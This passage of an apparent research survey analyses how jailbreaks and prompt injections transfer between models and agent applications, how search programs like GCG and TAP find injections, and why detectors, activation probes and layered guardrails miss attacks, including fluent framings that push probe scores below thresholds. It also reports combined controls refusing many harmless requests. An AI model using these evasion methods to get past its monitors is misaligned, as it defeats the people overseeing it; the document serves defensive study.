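Meta SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection, so the jump from under 5% to 32% is striking. At least part of the gap probably comes from the choice of emails. The replayed emails had probably already worked, whereas a benchmark also includes attacks that fail. In the first phase of the contest, the assistant called the email tool after only about 11% of submissions, even counting those that a detector caught, and fewer than 1% passed every test, so a random sample would be unlikely to succeed 58% of the time on GPT-4o.

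In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 emails work on the original model, and 150 of those 300 also work on a new one, so the replay rate is 50%. If another 100 of the remaining 9,700 emails work on the new model, the success rate for all 10,000 is only 2.5%. The first figure measures how often a proven attack still works after an upgrade, and the second measures how often an arbitrary attempt succeeds.

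Selecting emails that succeeded once can also make transfer look worse than it is, because some succeeded by luck and would fail if sent to the original model again. Even a replay on that model might therefore score well below 100%. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much of the drop to 22.8% on GPT-5 comes from the change of model. The entrants wrote for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, so an attacker who revised the emails against GPT-5 might exceed 22.8%.

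Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested newer models on 500 new emails, which GPT-5.4 wrote from descriptions of the 12 attack families they had derived from the contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and ten against GPT-5.2 (2%), so some of the contest's constructions still work in new wording. The rates are lower than in the replay, but that doesn't show that the newer models are safer. Nobody had selected these emails for earlier success or revised them after failures, so the rates are closer to those of a first attempt. The GitHub tests also cover 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but with only a handful of attacks.

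### Moving an attack to another application

For a change of application, Abdelnabi and colleagues kept GPT-4o and altered the task around it.

| Application | What changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Nothing | 58% |
| Coding agent | The system prompt, the user's task and the way the emails reached the model | 37% |
| File upload | The wording, the request and the tool | 28% |
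| Calendar deletion | The wording, the request and the tool | 45% |

The coding agent provides the cleanest of these tests, because the contest emails and their request stayed the same. The user asked the agent to analyse a data file that contained the emails, and the agent could still send email. The success rate fell by about a third, which suggests that many of the attacks did not depend on looking natural in an inbox. However, the new application was quite close to the old one, since the attacker wanted the same tool call.

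For the other two tasks, a language model rewrote successful emails to request a file upload or the deletion of calendar entries. These tests come closer to measuring whether a payload family still works when the request changes, but the rewriting may also have altered the construction. Either change could explain the gap between 28% and 45%, as could a difference in how readily GPT-4o uploads files and deletes events. The original emails had all worked before, so neither figure predicts how often a newly written attack would succeed.

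An attack can also become more successful when it is moved to another application. Isbarov and colleagues moved their two attacks on Anthropic's coding agent from GitHub to GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on all three platforms when placed in the configuration file. The attack on the access token failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab when placed in the description, but succeeded in every run on Hugging Face. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may give descriptions the same authority as configuration files, although they did not inspect the agent.

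Moving from a simulation to a live system is another change of application. Isbarov and colleagues compared 69 combinations of attack, model and task in live workflows and in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's tools. Of the 14 that succeeded live, ten failed in AgentDojo, and of the 55 that failed live, eight succeeded there. Two other simulators reproduced none of the 14 live successes. The comparison put the simulators at a disadvantage because many of the attacks relied on credentials that exist only on a real machine, and Isbarov and colleagues say that the simulators were not designed for this setting.

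In another case, an attack worked in all five runs when the project's owner launched it, but could not start when an outsider did. The workflow needs a piece of information that GitHub leaves out for outside contributions. The model was not involved in that failure, and no change to the attack text would have helped.

### Using transfer as a defence

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses transfer to detect jailbreaks. Before a prompt reaches the main model, a very small *draft model* writes 20 answers to it. Llama Guard 2, an existing safety classifier, then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it marks more than 15% of the answers (at least four) as unsafe, the system blocks the prompt. The user never sees these answers, so their quality hardly matters.

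The defence can catch a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe about 89% of the time. At a 10% chance per draft, that falls to about 13%, so attacks that transfer weakly would usually get through. Real drafts are not fully independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts.

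Cai and colleagues tested the system with jailbreaks made for three larger models, including Llama 3 70B. When the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M wrote the drafts, the rate of missed attacks was on average 32.4% lower than when Llama Guard 2 read only the prompt. Of the attack programs tested, the reduction was 57% for GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request, but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which writes more natural text. The system still accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard 2 alone. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the main model's full answer and checking it could take more than five minutes.

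The result may depend less on transfer than the name suggests. OPT-125M is a 2022 model with no safety training, so it has no refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to overcome. It may write something unsafe because the prompt contains a harmful request, whatever jailbreak surrounds it. If so, the check might also work on unfamiliar families. But the draft model must understand the request, and a model this small may not be able to read one in code or in a rare language.

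An adaptive attacker would look for a text that works on the main model but leads the draft model to produce only safe drafts. Cai and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. The findings on model similarity give some reason to doubt this expectation. If attacks transfer most reliably between models that represent text alike, many may work on the main model but not on a draft model hundreds of times smaller.

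## What jailbreaks and prompt injections have in common

Jailbreaks and prompt injections share many constructions, though in very different proportions, and programs built to search for jailbreaks can also find injections. Detectors carry over less well. Several that catch most jailbreaks miss most injections, especially those that contain a harmless request.

### Constructions from jailbreak research

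PIAtlas classifies prompt injections, but Damianakis and Psounis trace three of its techniques to jailbreak research. One gives the model a persona, another forbids it to refuse, and the third adds a string of characters with no readable meaning. All three occur at least once in the 8,663 templates they labelled. Each technique belongs to a larger class, so its share of the templates can't exceed that of the class.

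| Technique | Class it belongs to | Upper limit in benchmark templates | Upper limit in contest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Forbidding refusal | Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Meaningless string | Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |

The actual shares are probably lower, because scenario framing also covers fiction, simulations and games, and output coercion covers any fixed format for the reply. The 68.7% limit is too high to be informative because obfuscation includes every kind of encoding and rewording.

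One of the thirteen benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, allows a rough comparison with jailbreaks. Twenty of its 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at safety training, and the other four use only instruction manipulation. The published shares imply that 16 of the 20 jailbreaks use scenario framing and 17 use output coercion. Twenty templates from one source, including famous ones such as DAN, can't represent all jailbreaks, but each of these two classes appears in at least 80% of them and in at most 14% of the templates across all thirteen benchmarks.

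The same construction can also target a different obstacle in an injection than in a jailbreak. An order not to refuse normally targets the model's safety training. One template from the browser benchmark BrowseSafe instead declares a special operating mode and tells the agent to act without asking the user to confirm. This is meant to bypass the user, who might reject an action that the model may be willing to take.

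### When there is no refusal to weaken

Suppose a travel assistant reads hotel reviews for a user, and one review tells it to book the most expensive room. Like the hidden line in the CV, the request is harmless in itself but unauthorised, so a persona that weakens refusal would do little to help the attack. The attack succeeds if the model treats the review as a source of instructions.

Plain commands sometimes work. When Hofer and colleagues gave agents running Qwen3-4B a bare instruction from the attacker, it succeeded in about 25% of attempts on Slack messaging tasks and about 20% on banking tasks, but almost never on office or travel tasks.

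This limits what better refusal training can do. Chua and colleagues' training links a model's internal signals for harm and refusal, so it would probably have little effect on a request for a hotel room, which contains little harm to detect. Some injections must both pass as an instruction and overcome the refusal, such as a web page that tells a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. TaskTracker, one source in Damianakis and Psounis's corpus, contains harmful requests inserted into data like this.

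### Jailbreak search programs against agents

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues ran two search programs against agents, GCG and TAP, both of which began as tools for finding jailbreaks. GCG needs access to a model's internals. TAP, a successor to PAIR, needs only the model's responses and uses two other language models, one to write attack texts and one to score the results.

The tests used 80 pairs of tasks from four areas of AgentDojo: office work, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each area, the researchers paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker tasks.

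Each program could tailor an attack to one pair of tasks or look for a reusable text that would work across many. For the reusable texts, the researchers used 18 training pairs and left out travel so that they could test the texts in an unfamiliar area.

| Search program | Attack text | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Tailored to one pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP | Reusable | 45.2% | 4.7% |
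| GCG | Tailored to one pair | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG | Reusable | 24.1% | Under 1% |

GPT-5 wrote TAP's attack texts in these tests. GCG can't access GPT-5's internals, so its results against GPT-5 come from texts developed on open models. Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have been less able to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Both programs therefore carry over from jailbreaks to injections, but less successfully than their record might suggest. Hofer and colleagues note that jailbreak papers often report success rates above 80%, though these are only loosely comparable with the rates for injections because the models and tests differ. Injections are also harder because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details, while a jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden answer.

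An agent may appear willing to take an action but not complete it. TAP's scoring model judged each attack from the agent's first response, and only 52.3% of the attacks it rated successful against Qwen3-4B achieved their goal.

Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and tested each resulting text six times. On GPT-5, at least one attempt with a reusable TAP text succeeded on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored texts. The 5% average success rate may therefore matter less to an attacker who can keep trying.

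When the researchers moved reusable TAP texts to travel tasks, the texts' success rate fell only slightly on Qwen3-4B but dropped to zero on GPT-5. TAP also depended heavily on the model that wrote its attacks. When GPT-5 mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the reusable texts' success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5.

GCG's texts did not transfer well to models from other companies. The researchers selected 20 task pairs for which GCG had found texts that worked on Qwen3-4B, then tried those texts on seven other models. The texts succeeded in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reusable texts succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer most predictably between similar models.

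The successful texts also differed between models. Open claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but tended to fail on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked more like an ordinary part of the document or a necessary step in the user's task. When an attack failed, GPT-5 often responded with a request for more details from the user, even if the attack text included an instruction not to. A search program developed for jailbreaks can therefore find injections that look nothing like a typical jailbreak.

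GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these rates may not describe current models. Damianakis and Psounis mention preliminary tests of an automated search, guided by PIAtlas, against GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. They say a high share of tasks were broken at least once, but give no figures.

### Detectors tested on both kinds

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released classifiers on jailbreaks and injections. They were ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, to judge whether each text contained an injection.

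For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, and used it in every other test. The jailbreak set contained 396 attacks. The indirect injections came from the BIPIA benchmark, each with one instruction added to the end of an email or table. Sixty of these asked for scams or misinformation, and the other 150 asked for something harmless that the user had not requested, such as a reply in emoji or another language.

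| Result | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Indirect injections missed, harmful request | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Indirect injections missed, harmless request | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged in the jailbreak test | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
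| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

Every detector missed far more injections than jailbreaks, even when the attacker typed the injection directly. Differences in false positives complicate the comparison. For example, Prompt Guard 2's larger version missed only 1% of jailbreaks but flagged about one in six harmless prompts in that test. For ProtectAI-v2, the contrast is sharper when the threshold is reset for each test to flag 1% of that test's harmless texts. It then missed 14.1% of jailbreaks and 99.3% of the indirect injections with harmless requests.

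The language-model judge usually gave these injections higher scores than harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, so a lower threshold than the one from the first test could have caught more of them. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424, slightly worse than chance, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

Biswas then ran the indirect injections against two small Qwen models. The injections succeeded in 41% of attempts on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. Of the attacks that worked on the larger model, ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64% and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% and 97%.

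Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not help much either, because the classifiers gave missed attacks an average attack probability of about 1% or less. This is partly because all three thresholds were below 3%, so any missed attack had to score under 3%.

To find out why the detectors missed injections, Biswas compared harmful and harmless instructions, each alone and inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the harmful instructions an average score of 0.105 alone and 0.072 in a document, while the harmless ones scored 0.005 or less either way. Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content rather than to the presence of an instruction in a document.

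That explanation fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 better than ProtectAI-v2. When instructions appeared alone, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless ones a higher average score (0.523) than harmful ones (0.226). The average for harmless instructions fell to 0.070 when they appeared inside a document. In a further test, coherent text around an instruction lowered its score, but meaningless filler of the same length did not. The surrounding document seems to have hidden the instruction from this classifier, regardless of the instruction's content.

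The indirect results all depend on BIPIA, and the documents were unusually short, with a median of 19 tokens. Biswas also notes that jailbreaks resemble the data these classifiers were built to catch. The gap between the two kinds of attack may therefore come from the training data, and a classifier trained on more injections might narrow it.

### Training on both kinds together

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on a mixture of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The training set contained 504 attacks and 190 harmless prompts, drawn from a collection of injections and two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They compared detectors based on simple word statistics, numerical summaries of meaning, and two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some versions also used a hand-written score that rises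 when a text contains attempts to override instructions, imitate a system message or change the model's role.

They repeated the training with three random splits and tested the detectors on collections not used for training. In the next table, the best overall detector is the one with the highest macro-F1, which averages F1 over attacks and harmless texts. The percentages are recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

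| Test set | Best overall detector | A comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unused texts from the training collections | RoBERTa with the hand-written score, 96.0% | DeBERTa, 94.5% |
| Harmful prompts and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 52.2% | RoBERTa with the hand-written score, 58.8% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | Word statistics, 54.5% | DeBERTa, 60.0% |
| Injections and ordinary harmless prompts | Summaries of meaning with the hand-written score, 23.6% | RoBERTa with the hand-written score, 30.5% |

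Recall fell on both jailbreaks and injections when the texts came from new collections, so pooling the training data did not produce a reliable general detector. DeBERTa's figure of 60.0% is especially unstable, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three splits. The detectors had also seen both kinds of attack during training, so we can't tell from these results whether training on one kind helps a detector recognise the other. Researchers could find out by training one detector only on jailbreaks and another only on injections, then testing each on both.

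The harmless prompts came from NotInject, a set of 339 prompts that use words common in injections, such as "ignore", in innocent contexts. Biswas also used it. When Akinrele and Gowda added flags for typical attack phrases to the word statistics, recall on unused texts from the training collections rose from 62.5% to 63.7%. On the NotInject test it fell from 54.5% to 4.7%, because holding false positives at 5% now required a threshold that missed nearly every real attack.

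They also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses the same ProtectAI-v2 classifier. On the NotInject test, it caught only 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, which is consistent with the many false alarms Biswas found. On the larger injection test with ordinary harmless prompts, its macro-F1 of 0.72 almost matched that of their own best detector. A single score for "prompt injection detection" can depend as much on the harmless texts as on the attacks.

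### One class or two

Akinrele and Gowda treat detection as a single decision about whether a text is benign or adversarial. Many earlier schemes also cover both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Of the 29 in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison, at least 12 cover both, while ten cover only injections and six only jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues go further and count many injections as jailbreaks.

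Developers have good practical reasons to study jailbreaks and prompt injections together. An input classifier often receives a text without any information about the attacker's goal, and one text can violate both a safety rule and an application's instructions. Attackers also reuse constructions and search programs across the two kinds of attack, so a developer who studied them separately would duplicate much of the work.

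Hofer and colleagues object that people often conflate attacks with different aims. Damianakis and Psounis also distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections, so they exclude collections of harmful requests that have no application instructions to override.

The remedies differ too. A model can learn to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, whoever asks, but it needs to know who made the request before deciding whether to book a hotel room. For injections, Hofer and colleagues recommend isolating untrusted text, requiring verification steps and training models to judge the source of an instruction. Biswas wants detectors trained to recognise inserted instructions even when their content is harmless.

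Biswas's choice of test data shows how difficult that last task is. Biswas left out BIPIA documents that tell the model to recommend a book, because a detector might correctly classify them as safe. But under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, such an instruction is an injection if it overrides what the user asked for. As in Chang and colleagues' examples, a detector would also need access to the user's task.

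Researchers can use one list of constructions for jailbreaks and prompt injections and still report detection results separately. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model misses about 20% of a combined set of Biswas's 396 jailbreaks and the 150 indirect injections that make harmless requests. From that figure, a developer whose email agent mostly receives injections of that sort would expect the detector to miss one attack in five, but it would miss about seven in ten.

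## Why several controls can fail on the same input

A developer whose detector misses seven injections in ten will probably add a second control. The second control helps only to the extent that it stops injections the detector misses.

Attack texts in a payload family share features, and different controls depend on related features. A family that gets past one control will therefore often get past others, so combining controls may add little protection.

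The first premise is nearly true by definition, since the texts in a family are built the same way. But a control may depend on features that vary within the family, such as particular words. A whole family can still defeat a detector, as SAA defeated MTK on the two Llama models.

The second premise is less certain. Some controls look for odd wording and others for a harmful request, while a check on tool calls doesn't read the attack text at all. The conclusion can still be true if this premise is false, since each control may miss the same text for a different reason.

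### Controls aimed at different classes

Damianakis and Psounis match each of their six classes of construction with the defences aimed at it.

| Class | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Detecting that the model has drifted from its task; instruction-hierarchy training |
| Structural spoofing | Separating or marking untrusted text |
| Obfuscation | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encodings and improbable text |
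| Social engineering | Training the model to resist persuasion; verifying claimed authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | Training the model to behave the same way inside a story; limits on personas |
| Output coercion | Classifiers that read the answer; limits on dictating how it begins; checks on its format |

The classes in PIAtlas match defences neatly partly by definition, because PIAtlas includes a new class only if that class needs its own defence. Damianakis and Psounis leave class-by-class tests of released defences to future work.

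If the match is roughly right, controls aimed at different classes will often give different results on the same input, which is useful when either can block the text alone. Suppose an encoded command arrives with a forged note from a manager. A filter for encodings might stop it, and so might a check with the real manager. A control that only repairs part of the text helps less. For example, stripping fake markup from an attack leaves any forged note in place.

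Several controls can also fail together without sharing a weakness. For example, a forged note in plain prose contains no encoding, fake markup or demand about the format of the answer, so controls designed to detect those three features will all miss it.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) shows jailbreak detectors disagreeing on some attacks and failing together on others. It groups attacks by the program or collection that supplied them, which may not match how they were built. Llama Guard let through only 3% of the GCG prompts, while GradSafe let through 77%. On AutoDAN, Llama Guard let through 21% and GradSafe 4%. Used together, the two would let through at most 3% of the GCG prompts and 4% of the AutoDAN prompts, because a prompt would have to get past both. But on ActorAttack, which spreads an attack over a conversation, Llama Guard, GradSafe and a third detector, JBShield, each let through at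 least 98.5% of sessions, so at least 95% must have got past all three.

### The joint failure rate

Let X₁ be 1 when the first control misses an attack text and 0 when it catches it, and let X₂ do the same for the second control. The miss rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of X₁ and X₂ over all attack texts. The joint failure rate J is the share of texts that both controls miss, which is the average of X₁ × X₂.

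If the controls fail independently, J equals p₁p₂. The difference J − p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two misses. To turn it into a correlation, written ρ, we divide it by the two standard deviations. Since X₁ is always 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so its variance is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁). The same holds for X₂, which gives

ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and therefore

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

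Suppose each control misses 20% of attacks, so p₁ = p₂ = 0.2. The square root is then 0.16. With ρ = 0, the two controls together miss 0.04, or 4% of attacks. With ρ = 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, which is three times as many.

The second control still helps in the correlated case. Adding it lowers the miss rate from 20% to 12%, so it catches 40% of the attacks that the first control misses, compared with 80% if the controls failed independently. The gain disappears only if the second control misses every attack that the first one misses.

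A low correlation can be misleading when the miss rates are far apart. If one control misses 3% of attacks and another misses 72%, their correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.11. It reaches that maximum when the weaker control misses every attack that the stronger one misses, and the weaker control then adds no protection.

A high correlation doesn't identify its cause. Suppose a quarter of attack texts are hard to detect, and each of two controls misses 80% of these and none of the others. Each control then misses 20% of all attacks. If they fail independently within the hard quarter, both miss 64% of it, or 16% of all attacks. The correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.75, even though, on any given text, a miss by one control doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that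 varying difficulty is enough to make independently written programs fail together. The hard quarter might be a payload family, or a set of requests that the model readily grants in any wording.

### Three meanings of failing together

The formula applies only when both controls examine the same attack text. Researchers often run a separate attack against each control and then check whether the same requests got through, which answers a different question. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse:

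- **Shared vulnerability to a request.** The attacker may write a new text for each control. Can he obtain the same forbidden content past both?
- **Joint failure on a text.** Both controls receive the same text. Do both miss it?
- **Failure of the whole stack.** The attacker knows all the controls and attacks them together. How often does he succeed?

An attacker might get a request past a filter for strange wording by putting it in a fluent story, and past a guard model by encoding it. But if the guard would catch the story and the filter would catch the encoding, neither text gets past both controls. Testing both controls on the same existing texts can't predict whether the whole stack will fail either, because an attacker who faces the stack will look for new texts. Some controls also alter the prompt, which changes what later controls examine.

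Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities with seven controls and 100 harmful requests. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a 2023 open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak, and they repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily. They used two automated attackers, both with information about which control was in place. One is a genetic search that recombines ready-made sentences around an unchanged request. The other, a rewriting attacker, is a language model that reads the target's reply and revises the attack text. Each attacker made 300 attempts against every control, three for each request.

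| Control | What it does | Success of genetic search on Vicuna | Success of rewriting attacker on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the target model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags unusual surface patterns without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the target's activations near the input | 0.75 | 0.21 |
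| Middle-layer probe | Reads the target's activations halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Priming prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the genetic search's success rate. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five controls left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate. The rewriting attacker tried far fewer texts, which probably explains most of its lower success elsewhere.

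### A baseline for shared vulnerability

When the genetic search attacked each control separately, the same requests tended to get through. Correlations between controls ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. By themselves, these figures look like good evidence that the controls share weaknesses.

But Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, so repeated attacks should succeed on many of the same requests even without a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the search three times with no control in place. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with an average of 0.620.

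Agreement was higher than this baseline, the agreement between two attacks on a model with no controls, for five of the 15 pairs of controls, but by at most 0.026. These differences are too small to distinguish from noise, because the baseline's own three values differed by up to 0.094 and the uncertainty interval for a single pair was typically 0.343 wide.

The result held when the grading was checked. A language model had judged whether each attack succeeded. One of the researchers relabelled 618 responses without seeing the model's verdicts, mostly responses on which the model had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. With the new labels, the baseline was 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

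In an earlier version of the study, searches against different controls could use the same random numbers. If neither control affected the search, both searches would produce the same texts, making the controls look more alike than they were. The current version gives each search its own random numbers.

The correlations between the guard model and the other controls were much lower, from 0.014 to 0.110, but this is not good evidence that the guard complements them. The guard let through 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter 72%. With rates that far apart, their correlation of 0.110 is about as high as it could be. An attacker who could get a request past the guard could nearly always get it past the filter too.

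Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the association came from differences in request difficulty. They measured difficulty by each request's success rate in the undefended runs, and recalculated the correlation between each pair of controls after accounting for it. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty explained 71% of the association. A second method, which estimated the correlation that difficulty alone would produce, put the share at 83%.

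### One construction that passed four controls

To measure how often controls fail on the same text, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 100 final texts from each of eight genetic searches, one against each of seven controls and one against the bare model. They ran all 800 texts through every control. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, the token-anomaly statistic blocked seven, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

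The outcomes for the filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 on these texts only because neither control did anything, so Vicuna gave its usual answer with both. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, because otherwise two inactive controls look as if they share exactly the same weakness.

The inactive controls also weaken the baseline result. An attack through a control that never acts is just an attack on the bare model, so its correlation with other attacks should be close to 0.620. Fourteen of the 15 pairs contain at least one of the four controls that blocked few or no texts. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether controls that do stop attacks share weaknesses.

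It provides better evidence about construction because it also includes the same 100 requests in different forms. The table gives the share of texts that each control blocked on Vicuna.

| Control | Request alone | Request with a fixed optimised suffix | Request in a fluent frame from the genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
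| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The middle-layer probe catches most of the bare requests, which the likelihood filter misses, and the filter catches the suffixes, which the probe mostly misses. Both miss every fluent text. The requests are the same in all three columns, so the difference must come from how the texts are written.

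The fluent texts didn't have to be tailored to each control either. Texts found by searching against Vicuna with no controls succeeded on 76% of requests, and on 74–76% when Alotaibi and Ahmed put any one of the same four controls in front of the model.

One construction can therefore get past several controls, but the argument's second premise explains only part of the result. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic both detect unusual text, and fluent prose contains little that either would flag. The two probes measure something else, so they must have failed for other reasons.

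### A good probe that blocked nothing

The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, yet it blocked none of 300 attack texts.

The probe's AUROC was measured on ordinary requests. When the genetic search put the same requests in a fluent frame, their probe scores fell by an average of 66 points. The probe blocks only texts that score above −5.2, and the highest score of any attack text was −10.5, so it blocked none of them. The probe had learned to recognise the activations that harmful requests usually produce in the model, and the attack changed those activations.

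Lowering the threshold fixed MTK on Llama 2 but would not work here, because the attack texts now score in the same range as harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the existing threshold to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it already blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their jailbreak benchmark.

The early-layer probe was worse at recognising harm (AUROC 0.64) than at telling two harmless collections apart (0.87), so it seems to have learned mainly to recognise topics. These two probes were the most strongly correlated pair in the study, but they can hardly be detecting harm in the same way if one of them mostly detects topics.

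A control that blocks many attacks may still provide little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack texts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes hardly differed from those of the undefended model (correlation 0.965). The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. In *HE-Guardrail*, JBShield likewise blocked 28% of GCG prompts without lowering the attack success rate.

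### Why the guard model's result changed

The guard model let through 3% of attempts by the genetic search and 19% of attempts by the rewriting attacker. The number of texts tried can't explain the higher rate, because the rewriting attacker typically tried 24 per request and the genetic search 720.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to what each attacker changes. The genetic search adds framing sentences around the request but leaves its wording intact, and the guard flags the combination as an attempted jailbreak. The rewriting attacker rewords the request until the guard classifies it as harmless. Only the rewriting attacker got through the guard in 55 attempts, only the genetic search in six, and both in three. The explanation fits these counts, but it is based on reading the attack texts, not on a test that changed one feature at a time.

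Which control looks redundant depends on the attack family tested. A developer who had tested only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard provided nearly all the protection and that the other controls were unnecessary. Against the rewriting attacker, however, the guard was barely better than no control (0.19 versus 0.22), and the priming prompt was the most effective control, at 0.07.

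### Why separate tests misjudged the stack

A developer who has tested each control separately can estimate their combined performance by counting the requests that got past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of genetic-search attacks on the combined controls. In the table, the strongest single control is the one with the lowest attack success rate when tested alone.

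| Controls | Estimate from separate tests | Attack on the assembled controls | Strongest single control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All except the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

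With the guard in place, success was so rare that any method of estimating it would have been close. In the other five cases, the estimate was too optimistic by 7 to 10 percentage points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six controls together improved on the best single control, from 0.65 to 0.57, but this was less than half the improvement predicted from the separate tests.

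Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the controls, but for the pairs, chance in the search could account for most of it. Suppose we treat two runs against the bare model as tests of two controls. Each run succeeds on about 74% of requests and their correlation is 0.620, so the formula gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.67. This is 7 points below the true rate of 0.74, although there are no controls to interact. The estimate excludes a request whenever at least one of the separate searches fails on it by chance, which happens more often with more controls.

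Interactions between controls are much clearer in refusals of harmless requests, which involve no search. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each control 100 harmless requests, and 60 were refused by at least one control or by Vicuna behind it. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that Vicuna had answered when each control was tested alone. The priming prompt makes Vicuna more cautious, and the aggregator then takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt, so together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another collection.

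Correlation between controls reduces the total number of harmless requests they refuse. If the controls had refused harmless requests independently, about 81 of the first 100 would have been refused by at least one control. The actual figure was lower because the controls often refused the same requests. Combining the controls cancelled that advantage.

### Controls that examine different evidence

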